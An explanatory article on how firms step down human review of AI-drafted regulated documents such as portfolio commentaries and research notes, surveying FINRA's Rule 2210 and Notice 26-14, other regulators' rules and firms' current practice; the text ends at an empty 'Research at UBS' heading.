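# How human review is relaxed, stage by stage, for AI-drafted regulated content

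## What regulated content is and what it means to relax review

Regulated content is any document for which a named firm or person is accountable and whose accuracy, fairness or approval is governed by law or a professional regulator. Examples include reports to investment clients, financial advertising, equity research and solicitors' letters. Firms now use AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to write first drafts of these documents, so they have to decide how much of the output a person reads and whether that happens before or after the client receives it.

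Financial firms are adopting AI widely but cautiously. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites a 2026 survey in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level. More than half of industry respondents were piloting or deploying agentic AI (systems that take actions such as updating a record or starting a payment), though most of that deployment remained limited in scope and subject to human oversight.

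When AI drafts documents, a person usually approves every one at first. Staged autonomy is a plan to reduce that review in steps, each conditional on evidence from the step before. The written condition for taking a step is called a stage gate. For example, a firm might write that it will stop checking every document before release once its reviewers have found no serious errors for two quarters in a row.

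### Three examples

The first example is the quarterly portfolio commentary. A UK firm that manages a client's investments must send the client a periodic statement. Under the FCA's *COBS 16A.4 Periodic reporting*, a section of the regulator's handbook, a retail client normally receives one every three months. The statement must give a "fair and balanced review" of what the manager did and how the portfolio performed. For retail clients, it must also include, where they apply, the market value of each holding, the opening and closing cash balances, total fees and charges, dividends and interest received, and a comparison with any agreed benchmark. The commentary is the prose that explains these figures, so many of its sentences restate numbers already in the firm's records.

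Equity research notes have different readers and fall under different rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, applies its research rules to documents that analyse an individual share and contain enough information to support an investment decision. It excludes periodic reports to clients whose accounts the firm manages at its own discretion, so a portfolio commentary and a research note can discuss the same company under separate rules. FINRA's *Research Analyst Rules*, an overview page, describes requirements to keep research separate from investment banking and to print specific disclosures. A research note that omits a required disclosure can break the rules even if all its figures are correct.

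The third example, from law, is the letter before claim (also called a letter before action), which tells someone that a court case will follow unless the matter is settled. For disputes in England and Wales without a specialised protocol, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction* on pre-action conduct says the letter should include the basis of the claim, a summary of the facts, what the claimant wants and, if that is money, how the claimant calculated the amount. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in such a letter may face proceedings for contempt of court.

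These documents also differ in how likely their readers are to discover errors. The recipient of a letter before claim has a strong incentive to dispute its facts, but a client who reads that a bond fund returned 2.1% over the quarter has little reason to check the figure and may never find out if it is wrong.

### How a model drafts, and how drafts go wrong

Typically, the firm's software puts the relevant records, such as holdings, prices, trades and benchmark returns, into the model's input, along with instructions and perhaps a sample of the house style. The model then generates text a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. When the source data is good, the likely continuation is usually also true, but this procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the records. A firm that wants that check has to add it, using either software or a human reviewer.

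Drafts go wrong in three main ways. The model can invent a fact that isn't in the source data. For example, if the data shows that a share price fell 8%, the model may add a reason for the fall because commentaries usually give one. It can also misstate a fact in the data, for instance by reporting a return before fees as a return after fees, or by taking the benchmark figure from the wrong period. Finally, it can omit required content, such as a risk warning or the total of fees. Omissions happen easily when the instructions ask for short, readable prose, and they leave no odd sentence for a reader to notice. A material error is a mistake or omission serious enough to mislead the reader or breach a rule, such as a return with the wrong sign. A misspelt street name usually isn't material.

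Mills describes the general tendency, commonly called hallucination, as output that is plausible but not correct, and gives misreading a policy term as one possible result. He adds that the same model may answer similar questions differently when the wording or settings vary, and that its performance may decline as products and markets change. A good test result before launch therefore doesn't show how the system will perform a year later.

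System design can prevent some of these errors before review. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts, and noted that the system cannot propose case law, which language models are prone to inventing. A wealth manager could similarly have ordinary software insert every figure and let the model write only the surrounding text. That would prevent many misstated numbers, though the model could still invent an explanation for the figures.

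### The wealth manager example

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A wealth manager issues 10,000 client commentaries a quarter, each with 40 checkable claims. A language model drafts all of them from the firm's records.

A checkable claim is a statement that someone can compare with a record, such as the value of a holding, the quarter's return, the date of a sale or the fee. The manager's opinion on where interest rates are heading is not checkable, so it does not count towards the 40. Omissions do not count either, because they are not on the page. To find them, a reviewer needs a list of what the commentary had to contain.

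The detection rate is the share of erroneous items that a reviewer catches. The released-error rate is the share of released items that still contain a material error. Both rates count whole items, so a commentary with one materially wrong claim is erroneous even if its other claims are correct. A supplier who quotes accuracy per claim and a compliance officer who counts faulty commentaries can give very different numbers for the same system.

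### The stages in order

Staged autonomy usually begins with trial runs. The model drafts commentaries that the firm never releases to clients, so errors take up only staff time. These drafts are often for the same clients and quarter as commentaries that staff write as usual. Reviewers mark the errors in the model's drafts, which gives the firm its first error counts.

The next stage is pre-use review of every item. A person reads each draft, corrects it if needed, and approves or rejects it before anyone outside the firm sees it. The term comes from US securities regulation, where a registered principal, a qualified supervisor at a broker-dealer, must approve most communications to retail customers before use. Errors still go out when the reviewer misses them, and reviewers of machine output are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces without enough checking.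 A reviewer can also approve a commentary after reading it for tone, without checking its 40 claims.

Under post-use review, the firm releases each commentary when the draft is ready, and a person reads it afterwards, perhaps the same day or within a week. Every commentary reaches the client unchecked, and the firm remedies errors by issuing corrections. Correcting a commentary may undo most of the harm, but readers of a research note may have traded on it within minutes. If the person still reads every item with the same care, this stage saves no labour, but the firm gains speed and a full record of how the system performs without prior human review. Collins, who commented on a FINRA proposal to relax pre-use approval, supports moving some communications to post-use review backed by surveillance and training, but asks for more guidance on how firms should implement and document the change.

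Labour falls at the next stage, sampling review, where a person checks only some of the items, usually after release. Nobody at the firm ever reads the rest, and an error among them stays uncorrected unless a client complains. Review now serves mainly to estimate how many errors there are, since a small sample can't catch most of them. A random sample gives an estimate for all 10,000 commentaries. A sample that favours complex portfolios or new clients may turn up more errors per hour of reading, but it cannot by itself give the overall rate. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Garfield's founder, Philip Young, was watching all the documents the system generated at launch and planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in them.

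In exception routing, automated checks examine every draft. Some apply simple rules, such as requiring each figure to match the record and the fee statement to be present. Others use an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's output. A person handles the drafts that fail, and the software releases the rest unread, including any errors the checks cannot detect. A firm that wants to know how often released drafts contain errors therefore has to keep sampling them for human review.

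A firm's documents can be at different stages. Mills expects retail finance to tier its controls by risk, with more automation for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. The wealth manager might have a person check only a sample of the commentaries for simple portfolios, but still approve each one for clients who invest with borrowed money.

### Who drafts, who checks and who is answerable

Drafting a document, reviewing it and being accountable for it are three roles that can belong to different parties, though discussions of AI drafting often conflate them. Garfield's system drafts a letter from an invoice and any contract that the client uploads. Legal Futures reported that the client then reviews the facts in the letter before it goes out, and that Young also checked the generated documents during the launch. The SRA holds named solicitors, rather than the software or the client, responsible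 for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong.

If Young moves from checking every document to sampling, those solicitors remain just as responsible. In finance, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), the proposal on which Collins commented, restates that broker-dealers are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system generates them. The proposal would let firms decide, based on risk, which retail communications need approval before use, but it would leave the content standards and the firm's full responsibility in place. Mills writes that firms will also still be responsible for their services when they use third-party models.

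As review is relaxed, the person who answers for the content can know less about it. Under pre-use review, the executive who answers for the wealth manager's commentaries can at least say that a colleague read each one. Under exception routing, the same executive answers for thousands of documents that nobody has read, and has to rely on evidence about the process that produced them.

### The five-level autonomy scale

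Regulators and lawyers increasingly describe such arrangements with a scale from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by three researchers at the University of Washington. It sorts AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as produce text, by the role left to the user:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
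- Level 2, collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for feedback, and the user may have no way to edit the output directly.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it cannot proceed or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

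Feng and colleagues argue in the essay that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. The same drafting model can operate under pre-use review at one firm and under sampling at another. If the model improves, review at either firm stays the same until someone decides to relax it.

Mills adopts the five roles for retail finance but gives the AI less freedom in the last one, where the human observer monitors a system that acts within preset boundaries. This is closer to what a regulated firm would run than an agent with only an off-switch. The role names describe the human, which can be confusing because *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such frameworks, includes another scale in which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI.

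Neither Mills nor the essay places the stages of document review on the scale, but the roles allow a reasonable match, using Mills's version of level 5:

| Stage | When a person reads | What a person reads | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial runs | No release takes place | All drafts, or a chosen share | Any |
| Pre-use review | Before release | Every item | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Post-use review | After release | Every item | 5 |
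| Sampling review | Usually after release | A share of items | 5 |
| Exception routing | Before release | Items that fail automated checks | 4 for those items, 5 for the rest |

Trial runs fit any level because nothing leaves the firm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that a fully autonomous agent may be justified in a closed environment where its actions have no outside effect. Pre-use review spans three levels because reviewers work differently. A reviewer who rewrites drafts is a collaborator, one who returns them with comments is a consultant, and one who only accepts or rejects them is an approver, the role in which the essay warns of "meaningless rubber stamping". Exception routing spans two levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the same scale, describes level 4 as involving the user only when specified risks require approval,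 as happens with the person who receives the failed drafts.

The match is imperfect because the scale measures a person's part in the action, not how many items that person reads. Reviewing all 10,000 commentaries after use and spot-checking 50 are both level 5, although the full review gives the wealth manager a chance to correct any error and the spot check leaves nearly every commentary unread. A description of a review programme therefore needs to include the level, the timing of the check and the share of items it covers.

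## Which rules require a person to approve before release

A firm can relax its review only as far as the rules for its documents allow. Most financial regulators set standards for the content and hold the firm responsible for meeting them, but largely let the firm decide when people review documents and how much. FINRA's rule for US broker-dealers is an exception, because it requires a specified kind of person to approve certain documents before first use. FINRA now proposes to drop most of that requirement, partly because AI can produce documents faster than people can approve them.

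### FINRA's approval rule today

Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, usually called Rule 2210, every written communication to investors falls into one of three categories, depending on who receives it:

- A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail investors within any 30-day period.
- Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within the same period.
- An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, such as government bodies, employee benefit plans with at least 100 participants, and other broker-dealers. A firm can't use this category if it has reason to believe that someone will pass the document on to a retail investor.

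Only retail communications need a registered principal's approval before use, and some of those are exempt. Firms don't need approval for posts on interactive online forums, for items that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services, or for certain general market commentary that FINRA does not count as research and that makes no recommendation. They must still supervise all three as they would correspondence. A separate exemption covers material that another broker-dealer has already filed with FINRA, if FINRA's staff found that it appeared to meet the standards and the firm using it hasn't materially altered it.

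The 25-investor line can be hard to apply to AI-drafted documents. Suppose the wealth manager from the earlier example were a US broker-dealer. Each of its 10,000 commentaries discusses one client's portfolio and goes only to that client, so each would most likely count as correspondence and would not need a principal's approval before release. If the firm attached the same page of investment recommendations to every commentary, that page would reach 10,000 retail investors and would need approval. But if a language model made the same recommendation to each client in slightly different words, it would be unclear whether the firm had sent one retail communication or 10,000 pieces of correspondence.

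Under Rule 3110, FINRA's general supervision rule, a registered principal must still review correspondence, but the firm can decide how much to review based on risk. The rule's supplementary material says that opening a message does not count as reviewing it. For institutional communications, Rule 2210 requires written procedures for review by a principal. If those procedures don't require review of every item before first use, the firm must train its staff in them, document the training, and monitor whether staff follow them. FINRA sets no minimum share of items for the principal to read, so a US broker-dealer can already use post-use review or sampling for much of what it writes.

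Firms must also record the principal's name and the approval date for each approved item. If no principal approved a retail or institutional item before use, the firm must record the name of the person who prepared or distributed it. When a model writes the text and software sends it, the firm still has to decide whose name to record.

Filing is a separate requirement from approval. Broker-dealers must file some retail communications, including most that promote a particular mutual fund, with FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department within 10 business days of first use. They don't have to refile a template if the only changes are updated statistics and new narrative about past market events or factual changes in the portfolio. Many quarterly fund commentaries could fit that description. But the narrative must not include predictions, so a model that adds a remark about next quarter's interest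 rates could take the document outside the exemption without anyone noticing.

### What Notice 26-14 would change

FINRA's Regulatory Notice 26-14, published on 9 July 2026, proposes a risk-based approach in which each broker-dealer would set out in written procedures which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to suit the firm's business, size and structure, and be reasonably designed to ensure that its communications meet the content standards. Firms could also continue to approve every retail communication before use, and FINRA expects that some will if they find it cheaper or more suitable than building a risk-based system.

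A firm that no longer approved every communication before release would take on the training, documentation and surveillance duties that already apply to institutional communications. It would also have to keep evidence that it had carried out its procedures and show it to FINRA on request.

To decide what needs approval, firms would consider eight factors:

1. how complex the product or service is, and how well the firm or its representative knows it;
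2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including people whom the firm paid to contribute and people who endorse the content;
3. whether it makes a recommendation or promotes a product or service;
4. whether the product or service comes from an affiliate or another third party;
5. whether it appears to be tailored to a specific audience or person;
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons;
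7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any history of problems with particular products, services or methods, as found in reviews by the firm or by regulators.

The list is open-ended and its factors are unweighted. A commentary on one of the firm's own funds, sent to all the fund's investors, would involve several of them because it promotes a product and contains a lot of performance data, while a general article explaining how bonds work would involve almost none. The factors therefore support keeping a person's approval for documents with many figures, which a firm may also be keen to automate.

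None of the eight factors is the measured accuracy of the system that wrote the draft. The closest is the history of past problems, which a new system doesn't have. A firm could add accuracy to its own criteria, and would have to if it wanted a stage gate based on evidence. FINRA does not propose an error threshold or a trial period, so the firm would write its own stage gates. It might have to defend them later, because FINRA warns that it could take enforcement action over supervisory procedures that aren't reasonably designed, as well as over communications that break the rules.

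The filing rules would limit how far some firms could relax review. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it with FINRA, and FINRA intends to keep that requirement. If a firm must file a fund advertisement within 10 business days of first use, dropping pre-use approval would delay the principal's check by at most two weeks. The firm could move such advertisements to post-use review, but not to sampling unless a filing exemption applied. FINRA does not state this limit in the notice, but it follows from the two provisions together.

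The proposal would also relax one filing deadline. Broker-dealers must now file marketing that compares a fund company's funds with others, using a ranking the company created itself, at least 10 business days before use and wait for FINRA's changes. Under the proposal, they could publish first and file within 10 business days. FINRA acknowledges that investors might act on misleading information before it is corrected, but considers the risk low, partly because most past filings of this kind complied with its rules. In 2025, its staff took an average of 15 business days to review items filed after use. Adding the 10 business days allowed for filing, a misleading comparison could circulate for about five weeks before the firm received FINRA's letter.

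FINRA would make the rule stricter for new broker-dealers by starting their one-year review period at their first filing instead of when they become members. During that year, they must file widely distributed retail communications before using them. On average, new members don't file anything until 111 business days after joining, so under the current rule much of the year passes with nothing to review.

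FINRA's proposal keeps the general content standards, which require communications to be fair and balanced, to give readers a sound basis for evaluating the facts, and to leave out no material fact if the omission would make them misleading. It would delete some more specific requirements for communications that recommend securities, including disclosure of whether the firm makes a market in the security (regularly offers to buy and sell it) and whether the author has a financial interest in it. Firms would rely instead on the general standards and a new ban on referring to past recommendations in an unbalanced way. A reviewer or a computer program can easily compare an AI-drafted text with a fixed list of disclosures, but deciding whether the text is balanced takes judgment. The proposal would therefore make part of the checking harder to automate, and it would also give firms more freedom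 over who checks their recommendations.

### AI as author and as reviewer

FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so a communication falls into the same category whether a person or a model wrote it. In the notice, however, FINRA accepts that pre-use approval is difficult to apply to AI-generated text. To tell which standard applies, a firm has to know how widely it will distribute an item and whether the item recommends or promotes something. A chatbot's answer to one customer might count as correspondence at first, but as a retail communication by the end of the month if many customers receive the same answer. The speed and volume of AI output make such cases harder to track.

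The factor concerning the preparer's qualifications is also hard to apply, since a model has no professional qualifications. FINRA says a firm may instead consider the qualifications and experience of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool, though these people may never see a particular document it drafts.

AI can also do some of the reviewing. FINRA says that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system if the firm vets and tests them and monitors whether they work as expected. It also suggests that firms set up governance processes to address hallucinations and data protection. A program could screen every draft and highlight doubtful figures, but under the current rule a registered principal must still approve each retail communication that needs approval. Some commenters told FINRA that this requirement was "incongruous" with extensive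 use of AI to supervise, review or approve communications.

Under the proposal, a firm could use exception routing for categories it had removed from pre-use approval. How much a principal would then have to read is less clear. FINRA still describes the firm's procedures as providing for review by a qualified principal, but it doesn't specify what share of items the principal must review or how soon after release. It also asks firms how they currently use AI to generate, supervise, review or approve communications, which suggests it hasn't settled its position on AI approval.

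FINRA also asks what difficulties firms have in supervising and keeping records of factual messages that systems generate without human involvement in the content, such as account balances, order updates and price alerts. These messages resemble the parts of a portfolio commentary that ordinary software can fill in from the firm's records, and they seem a natural place for FINRA to let firms use the least human review.

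### Who supports the proposal and who has doubts

Much of the pressure for change came from the industry. FINRA lists about two dozen letters from 2025 that raised Rule 2210. Most came from broker-dealers, insurers, fund companies and their trade associations, including Robinhood, Fidelity and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association. The list also includes a letter from the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, a group of lawyers who represent investors.

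People who do this work have also written in support of Notice 26-14. Mannello, who has experience reviewing communications, objects in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the current rule often demands the same level of review for different kinds of item. Arroyave, who has an operational background in communications compliance, strongly supports a risk-based framework. Like Collins, he wants more guidance from FINRA, in his case on governing the technology that would do the work. He also argues that supervision starts with capture, meaning a complete record of what the firm sent. This matters for any firm considering post-use review or sampling, because if some messages never reach the archive, nobody can review them later, and a sample from the archive won't represent everything that clients received.

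The International Council for Derivative Trading argues that FINRA designed pre-use approval for firms that produced a countable number of separate documents, and that those conditions no longer exist. As evidence of volume, it cites the 172,898 retail communications that FINRA reviewed after first use over three years. That figure doesn't show much about AI, because it covers all firms' mandatory filings for particular products and doesn't record how the firms wrote them. According to FINRA, 593 firms made filings of either kind over the period, with a median of eight each. A few firms file many communications, and many more communications never need filing, but the typical filing firm doesn't appear to be overwhelmed by the material it files.

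The council makes a stronger point when it asks FINRA to confirm that, for AI-generated communications, the relevant qualifications are those of the reviewer of record. That would stop a firm from relying on the expertise of the engineers who tested a model when the person approving its output doesn't understand the product. But under sampling or exception routing, most items wouldn't have a reviewer of record, so FINRA would still need to say whose qualifications counted.

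State regulators are more cautious. Three days after comments closed, Corso (2026) reported in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* that a coalition of state regulators had urged FINRA to monitor more closely how broker-dealers use AI and social media to communicate with the public. The description fits the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state and provincial securities regulators. In a July 2025 letter about an earlier FINRA notice, NASAA (2025) had already warned of significant unintended consequences, such as hallucinated or misleading output, if firms used new technologies without fully understanding, vetting and testing them.

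The disagreement is partly about facts. Supporters believe that training and surveillance can protect investors about as well as a principal who reads each item, at least for low-risk material. FINRA agrees and does not expect a material loss of protection, though it concedes that some communications may receive less oversight. FINRA's filing records can't be used to test this, because a principal had to approve each communication before the firm filed it, so the records include no unapproved ones for comparison.

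### Where the proposal stands

Notice 26-14 is only a request for comment, so broker-dealers must still follow the existing approval requirement. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026. To amend the rule, FINRA would have to file a proposed change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which would publish it for further comment before deciding whether to approve it. No such filing had turned up by early November 2026.

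On 15 October 2026, the SEC approved a change to Rule 2210 that is separate from this proposal. It covers projections of investment performance, which FINRA had generally banned. The amendment lets broker-dealers publish projections and target returns under certain conditions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026). Firms need written procedures to ensure that a projection suits its audience's likely financial situation and objectives, and they must disclose the assumptions and risks and keep records of the source. They can't use the exception yet because FINRA still has to set a start date, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*.

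The projections amendment is still a useful guide to what might happen with Notice 26-14. FINRA's earlier version, from 2023, would have allowed projections only for a defined class of investors that excluded most retail customers. NASAA (2026) shared the concern behind that limit, that retail investors might misread projections or rely on them too much. The version the SEC approved relies instead on each firm's procedures for identifying a suitable audience. FINRA proposes the same kind of change for approvals, replacing a fixed rule with the firm's own documented judgment. The SEC approved the projections amendment almost eight months after releasing FINRA's filing in February. If FINRA had filed the approval changes as soon as comments closed, a similar pace would mean a decision in about May 2027.

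### Research reports have separate safeguards

The proposal would leave the approval of retail research almost unchanged. FINRA explains in the notice that, under its draft of Rule 2210(b)(1)(B), firms' procedures must still provide for a qualified registered principal to review retail research reports before first use. The requirement would move from the rule into each firm's procedures, but firms couldn't opt out. A supervisory analyst, who is specially qualified to review research and must have technical expertise in the product, could still do this review instead.

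FINRA confirmed in a 2015 answer in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Advertising Regulation* that research sent only to institutional investors falls under the looser institutional standard. A broker-dealer can therefore send an AI-drafted note to pension funds without a principal's prior approval if its procedures allow that, but it needs that approval to release the note to the public.

Rule 2241 adds duties for research on shares. The SEC approved it in July 2015 as a modified version of an older rule on research analysts (Federal Register, 2015). It requires firms to have procedures designed to ensure that the purported facts in their research come from reliable information. A firm that lets a model add explanations for share price movements therefore needs a way to trace those explanations to a source. Investment bankers might want to please the companies that pay them for advice,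 so the rule also bars them from reviewing or approving research before publication, even if the firm is short of other reviewers.

European rules restrict reviewers even more. Under Article 37 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565, people other than financial analysts may not check the factual accuracy of draft investment research before release if it includes a recommendation or a target price. They may review such a draft only to verify that the firm is meeting its legal obligations. A European bank therefore could not have a central team of non-analysts fact-check many of its AI-drafted research notes. The restriction refers to persons, so it appears not to cover automated checks.

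In the US, analysts must also personally certify their research reports under the SEC's 2003 Regulation Analyst Certification (Regulation AC). Each report must include a statement by the analyst that the views in it accurately reflect their own views about the securities and companies discussed. The analyst must also state whether any part of their pay was, is or will be related to the report's specific recommendations or views. The regulation defines a research analyst as a natural person primarily responsible for preparing the report's content, so a firm can't name an AI model as the analyst.

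Regulation AC doesn't prohibit AI drafting. An analyst can read a model's draft, change what they disagree with and then truthfully certify that the result reflects their views. They could hardly do so for a report they hadn't read. Since the certification has to appear in the report, the analyst must in practice read the report before release, although the regulation has no explicit review requirement. Regulation AC also applies to institutional research, which closes much of the gap left by Rule 2210. But the certification covers only the analyst's views and pay, so an analyst can truthfully certify a view based on a revenue figure that the model got wrong.

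Rule 2210 bans projections but has long made an exception for analysts' price targets. The exception applies only if the target has a reasonable basis and the report explains the valuation method and the risks that could prevent the share from reaching the target. If a model cuts the paragraph on risks while shortening the draft, the price target no longer qualifies.

### Investment advisers have no approval rule

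US firms that manage portfolios for clients are usually investment advisers, which answer to the SEC or state regulators rather than FINRA, though some are also broker-dealers and must follow both sets of rules. The SEC's Marketing Rule for advisers, Rule 206(4)-1, has no equivalent of the registered principal. The SEC's 2019 proposal required a designated employee to review and approve most advertisements before use, but the SEC dropped this requirement from the final version in December 2020. Advisers must instead have procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations. The SEC mentioned pre-use review, risk-based sampling and pre-approved templates as possible methods.

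An adviser can therefore use sampling to review its marketing now, but it still needs a reasonable basis for believing it can substantiate every material statement of fact if the SEC asks. For AI-drafted advertisements, the simplest way to meet that standard may be to store the source record for each claim when the model writes it, since reconstructing the evidence later would be slow.

The Marketing Rule wouldn't normally cover the wealth manager's quarterly commentaries. It applies to communications that offer advisory services, and a report to an existing client about their own portfolio usually doesn't offer them unless it also promotes something new. The adviser still owes its clients a fiduciary duty and must not mislead them, but no SEC rule requires a person to read each commentary before release.

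FINRA presents Notice 26-14 partly as a way to bring the treatment of broker-dealers closer to that of advisers, but the two regimes would still differ. The National Law Review reports FINRA's warning that material containing projections would not automatically satisfy Rule 2210 just because it was prepared in compliance with the Marketing Rule. A firm subject to both rules can't assume that a review process designed for one is enough for the other.

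### Hong Kong, Singapore, the UK and the EU

Hong Kong is more restrictive about language models in particular. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses investment firms there, issued a circular on generative AI language models in November 2024. It classes as high-risk any use of a model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research. For these uses, the SFC expects firms to have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. It also expects them to validate the model, keep monitoring it, and test whether its answers stay reliable when users phrase their prompts differently.

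On its face, this rules out post-use review, sampling and exception routing for AI-drafted research in Hong Kong, however accurate the model is. The SFC allows firms to apply its other requirements in proportion to risk, and a commentary that only reports past performance might qualify as a lower-risk use. But portfolio commentaries often also suggest what the client should do next, and one such sentence could turn the document into investment advice. A firm that wanted to relax review would therefore have to control what its model wrote about, as well as how accurately it wrote.

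Singapore's proposed guidelines on managing AI risk are more flexible and do not prescribe pre-use approval for any particular type of document. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted on them in November 2025. Under the draft, financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess the risk of each, based on its potential impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it. They would then apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to that risk. Removing a reviewer increases reliance on the AI, so a firm that moved from pre-use review to sampling would have good reason to redo the assessment.

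In the UK, the FCA requires firms' communications with clients to be fair, clear and not misleading, but it doesn't require a particular grade of supervisor to approve each one. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, however, a business that the FCA has not authorised generally can't advertise an investment unless an authorised firm has approved the content. An authorised wealth manager doesn't need that approval for its own financial promotions or client reports.

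The FCA's Consumer Duty, a set of rules on how firms treat retail customers, also requires firms, where appropriate, to test communications before sending them and monitor their effect afterwards. The tests mainly check whether customers understand the material, so a commentary could pass easily and still give the wrong return. The Mills Review is a report to the regulator and creates no new duty or exemption. How far a UK firm can relax review therefore depends on existing rules, which the FCA wrote mostly without AI drafting in mind.

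Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies from 2 August 2026 and covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever uses the AI system to produce such text must disclose that it is artificially generated, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher therefore can't avoid disclosure just by accepting responsibility for text that nobody has checked.

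Article 50(4) doesn't require human review, so a publisher may release unread text if it adds the label. If a bank that publishes AI-drafted economic commentary on its website moves from reading every article to reading a sample, it will probably have to label the articles that nobody reads, although it might argue that a well-run automated process amounts to editorial control. Private client reports are unlikely to count as text published to inform the public. For those, the limits on relaxing review come from financial regulation.

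### What each regime lets a firm relax

| Regime | Human check required before release | What a firm can relax | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2210, retail communications | A registered principal approves each item, with some exceptions | Review of exempt items, such as forum posts and material that neither recommends nor promotes | In force |
| FINRA Rule 2210, correspondence and institutional communications | None fixed for every item | Timing and share of items, under risk-based procedures | In force |
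| FINRA Notice 26-14 | Retail research, plus the categories that the firm selects | Pre-use approval of other retail communications, in return for training, surveillance and evidence | Request for comment, closed September 2026 |
| US research: Rules 2210 and 2241, Regulation AC | Principal or supervisory analyst for retail research; the analyst's certification for all research reports | Who or what writes the first draft; principal's prior approval for institutional research | In force |
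| SEC Marketing Rule | None specified | Timing and share of items, if procedures are reasonably designed and the firm can substantiate its claims | In force |
| Hong Kong SFC circular | A person checks AI-generated recommendations, advice and research for factual accuracy | Review of lower-risk uses | Issued November 2024 |
| Singapore MAS guidelines | None specified; human oversight in proportion to risk | Timing and share of items, according to the risk assessment | Draft of November 2025 |
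| UK FCA rules | None specified for an authorised firm's own communications | Timing and share of items, if communications remain fair, clear and not misleading | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | None; review and editorial responsibility together remove the duty to label | Review of public-interest text, if the publisher labels it as AI-generated | Applies from August 2026 |

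## How financial firms review AI-drafted client reports and research

Most large financial firms that have described how they use language models to draft client reports or research have a person approve each draft before a client sees it, so they are still at pre-use review. Finance also has a great deal of text that nobody approves item by item, but most of it comes from fixed templates and formulas. No large firm appears to have published what evidence it would require before checking fewer drafts of AI-drafted research or portfolio commentary.

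### Portfolio commentary at Morgan Stanley

The best-documented tool for client reports is Auto Commentary, part of the Aladdin Wealth software that the asset manager BlackRock sells to wealth managers. Morgan Stanley was the first to adopt it, in October 2025. BlackRock's *Aladdin Wealth Launches AI-Enabled Commentary Tool for Wealth Advisors* (2025) lists three inputs to the tool: Aladdin Wealth's data and risk analytics, the wealth manager's own market outlook, and details of the client's holdings and investment preferences.

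Suppose an adviser is about to meet a client who owns a lot of technology shares. The software gathers hundreds of data points about the portfolio, and the model summarises those it treats as most relevant. InvestmentNews' *BlackRock debuts AI-powered commentary tool for advisors* (2025) describes the output as bullet points in a template, not a full script or email. One bullet might be that the technology holding is too large for the client's objectives or conflicts with the firm's market view. The adviser then reviews, edits and approves the draft, according to BlackRock's *The AI-Enabled Advisor*, an article based on an interview with Ted Stratigos, the head of Aladdin Wealth.

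An adviser can check each bullet against the platform's figures or the firm's outlook. Omissions are harder to spot, since the model chose from hundreds of data points. If the adviser only uses the bullets as speaking notes, the client never receives the text, but pasting them into an email makes them a written communication that the firm has to supervise.

BlackRock says it developed guardrails with its risk, legal, information security and model governance teams, and designed the tool to explain analytics without making predictions or giving advice. After launch, it scaled back or switched off some features, partly to stay within compliance limits. BlackRock has disclosed no other change in the tool's scope, and it does not name the features or explain what prompted the decision.

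All of this information comes from the company that sells the tool. BlackRock says advisers should "review, edit, and approve" the drafts, while Morgan Stanley's statement at the launch was about the time advisers would save on gathering data. Neither firm has published how often advisers correct or reject a draft, or how many errors they miss, so outsiders can't distinguish a team that rewrites half its drafts from one that approves them unread.

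### Vanguard's text for other firms' advisers

Vanguard, another large asset manager, supplies AI drafts to financial advisers outside the company, who deal with the clients themselves. In May 2025 it launched a tool that summarises its most-read market articles. Advisers can adjust each summary to a client's financial knowledge, stage of life and preferred tone, and the tool generates the necessary disclosures, according to ThinkAdvisor's *New AI Tool Helps Advisors Write Custom Market Notes for Clients* (2025).

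A summary of a published article is relatively easy to review because the adviser has a single source to compare it with. But every change of settings can produce a new version, and approving one version does not show that the next is accurate. The announcement also does not say whether the model writes the disclosures or ordinary software inserts approved wording, which would be safer.

Vanguard's newer tool, Expert Insights, goes further. Vanguard (2026) says it turns portfolio data into "client-ready observations and recommendations". According to InvestmentNews' *Fintech bytes*, Vanguard was piloting it with selected advisers in 2026 and planned to add it to a widely available portfolio tool later that year. This staged launch would increase the number of users but doesn't necessarily change how each draft is reviewed. No published error rate has turned up for either tool, nor has any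 condition that Expert Insights had to meet before the pilot ended.

### Research at UBS

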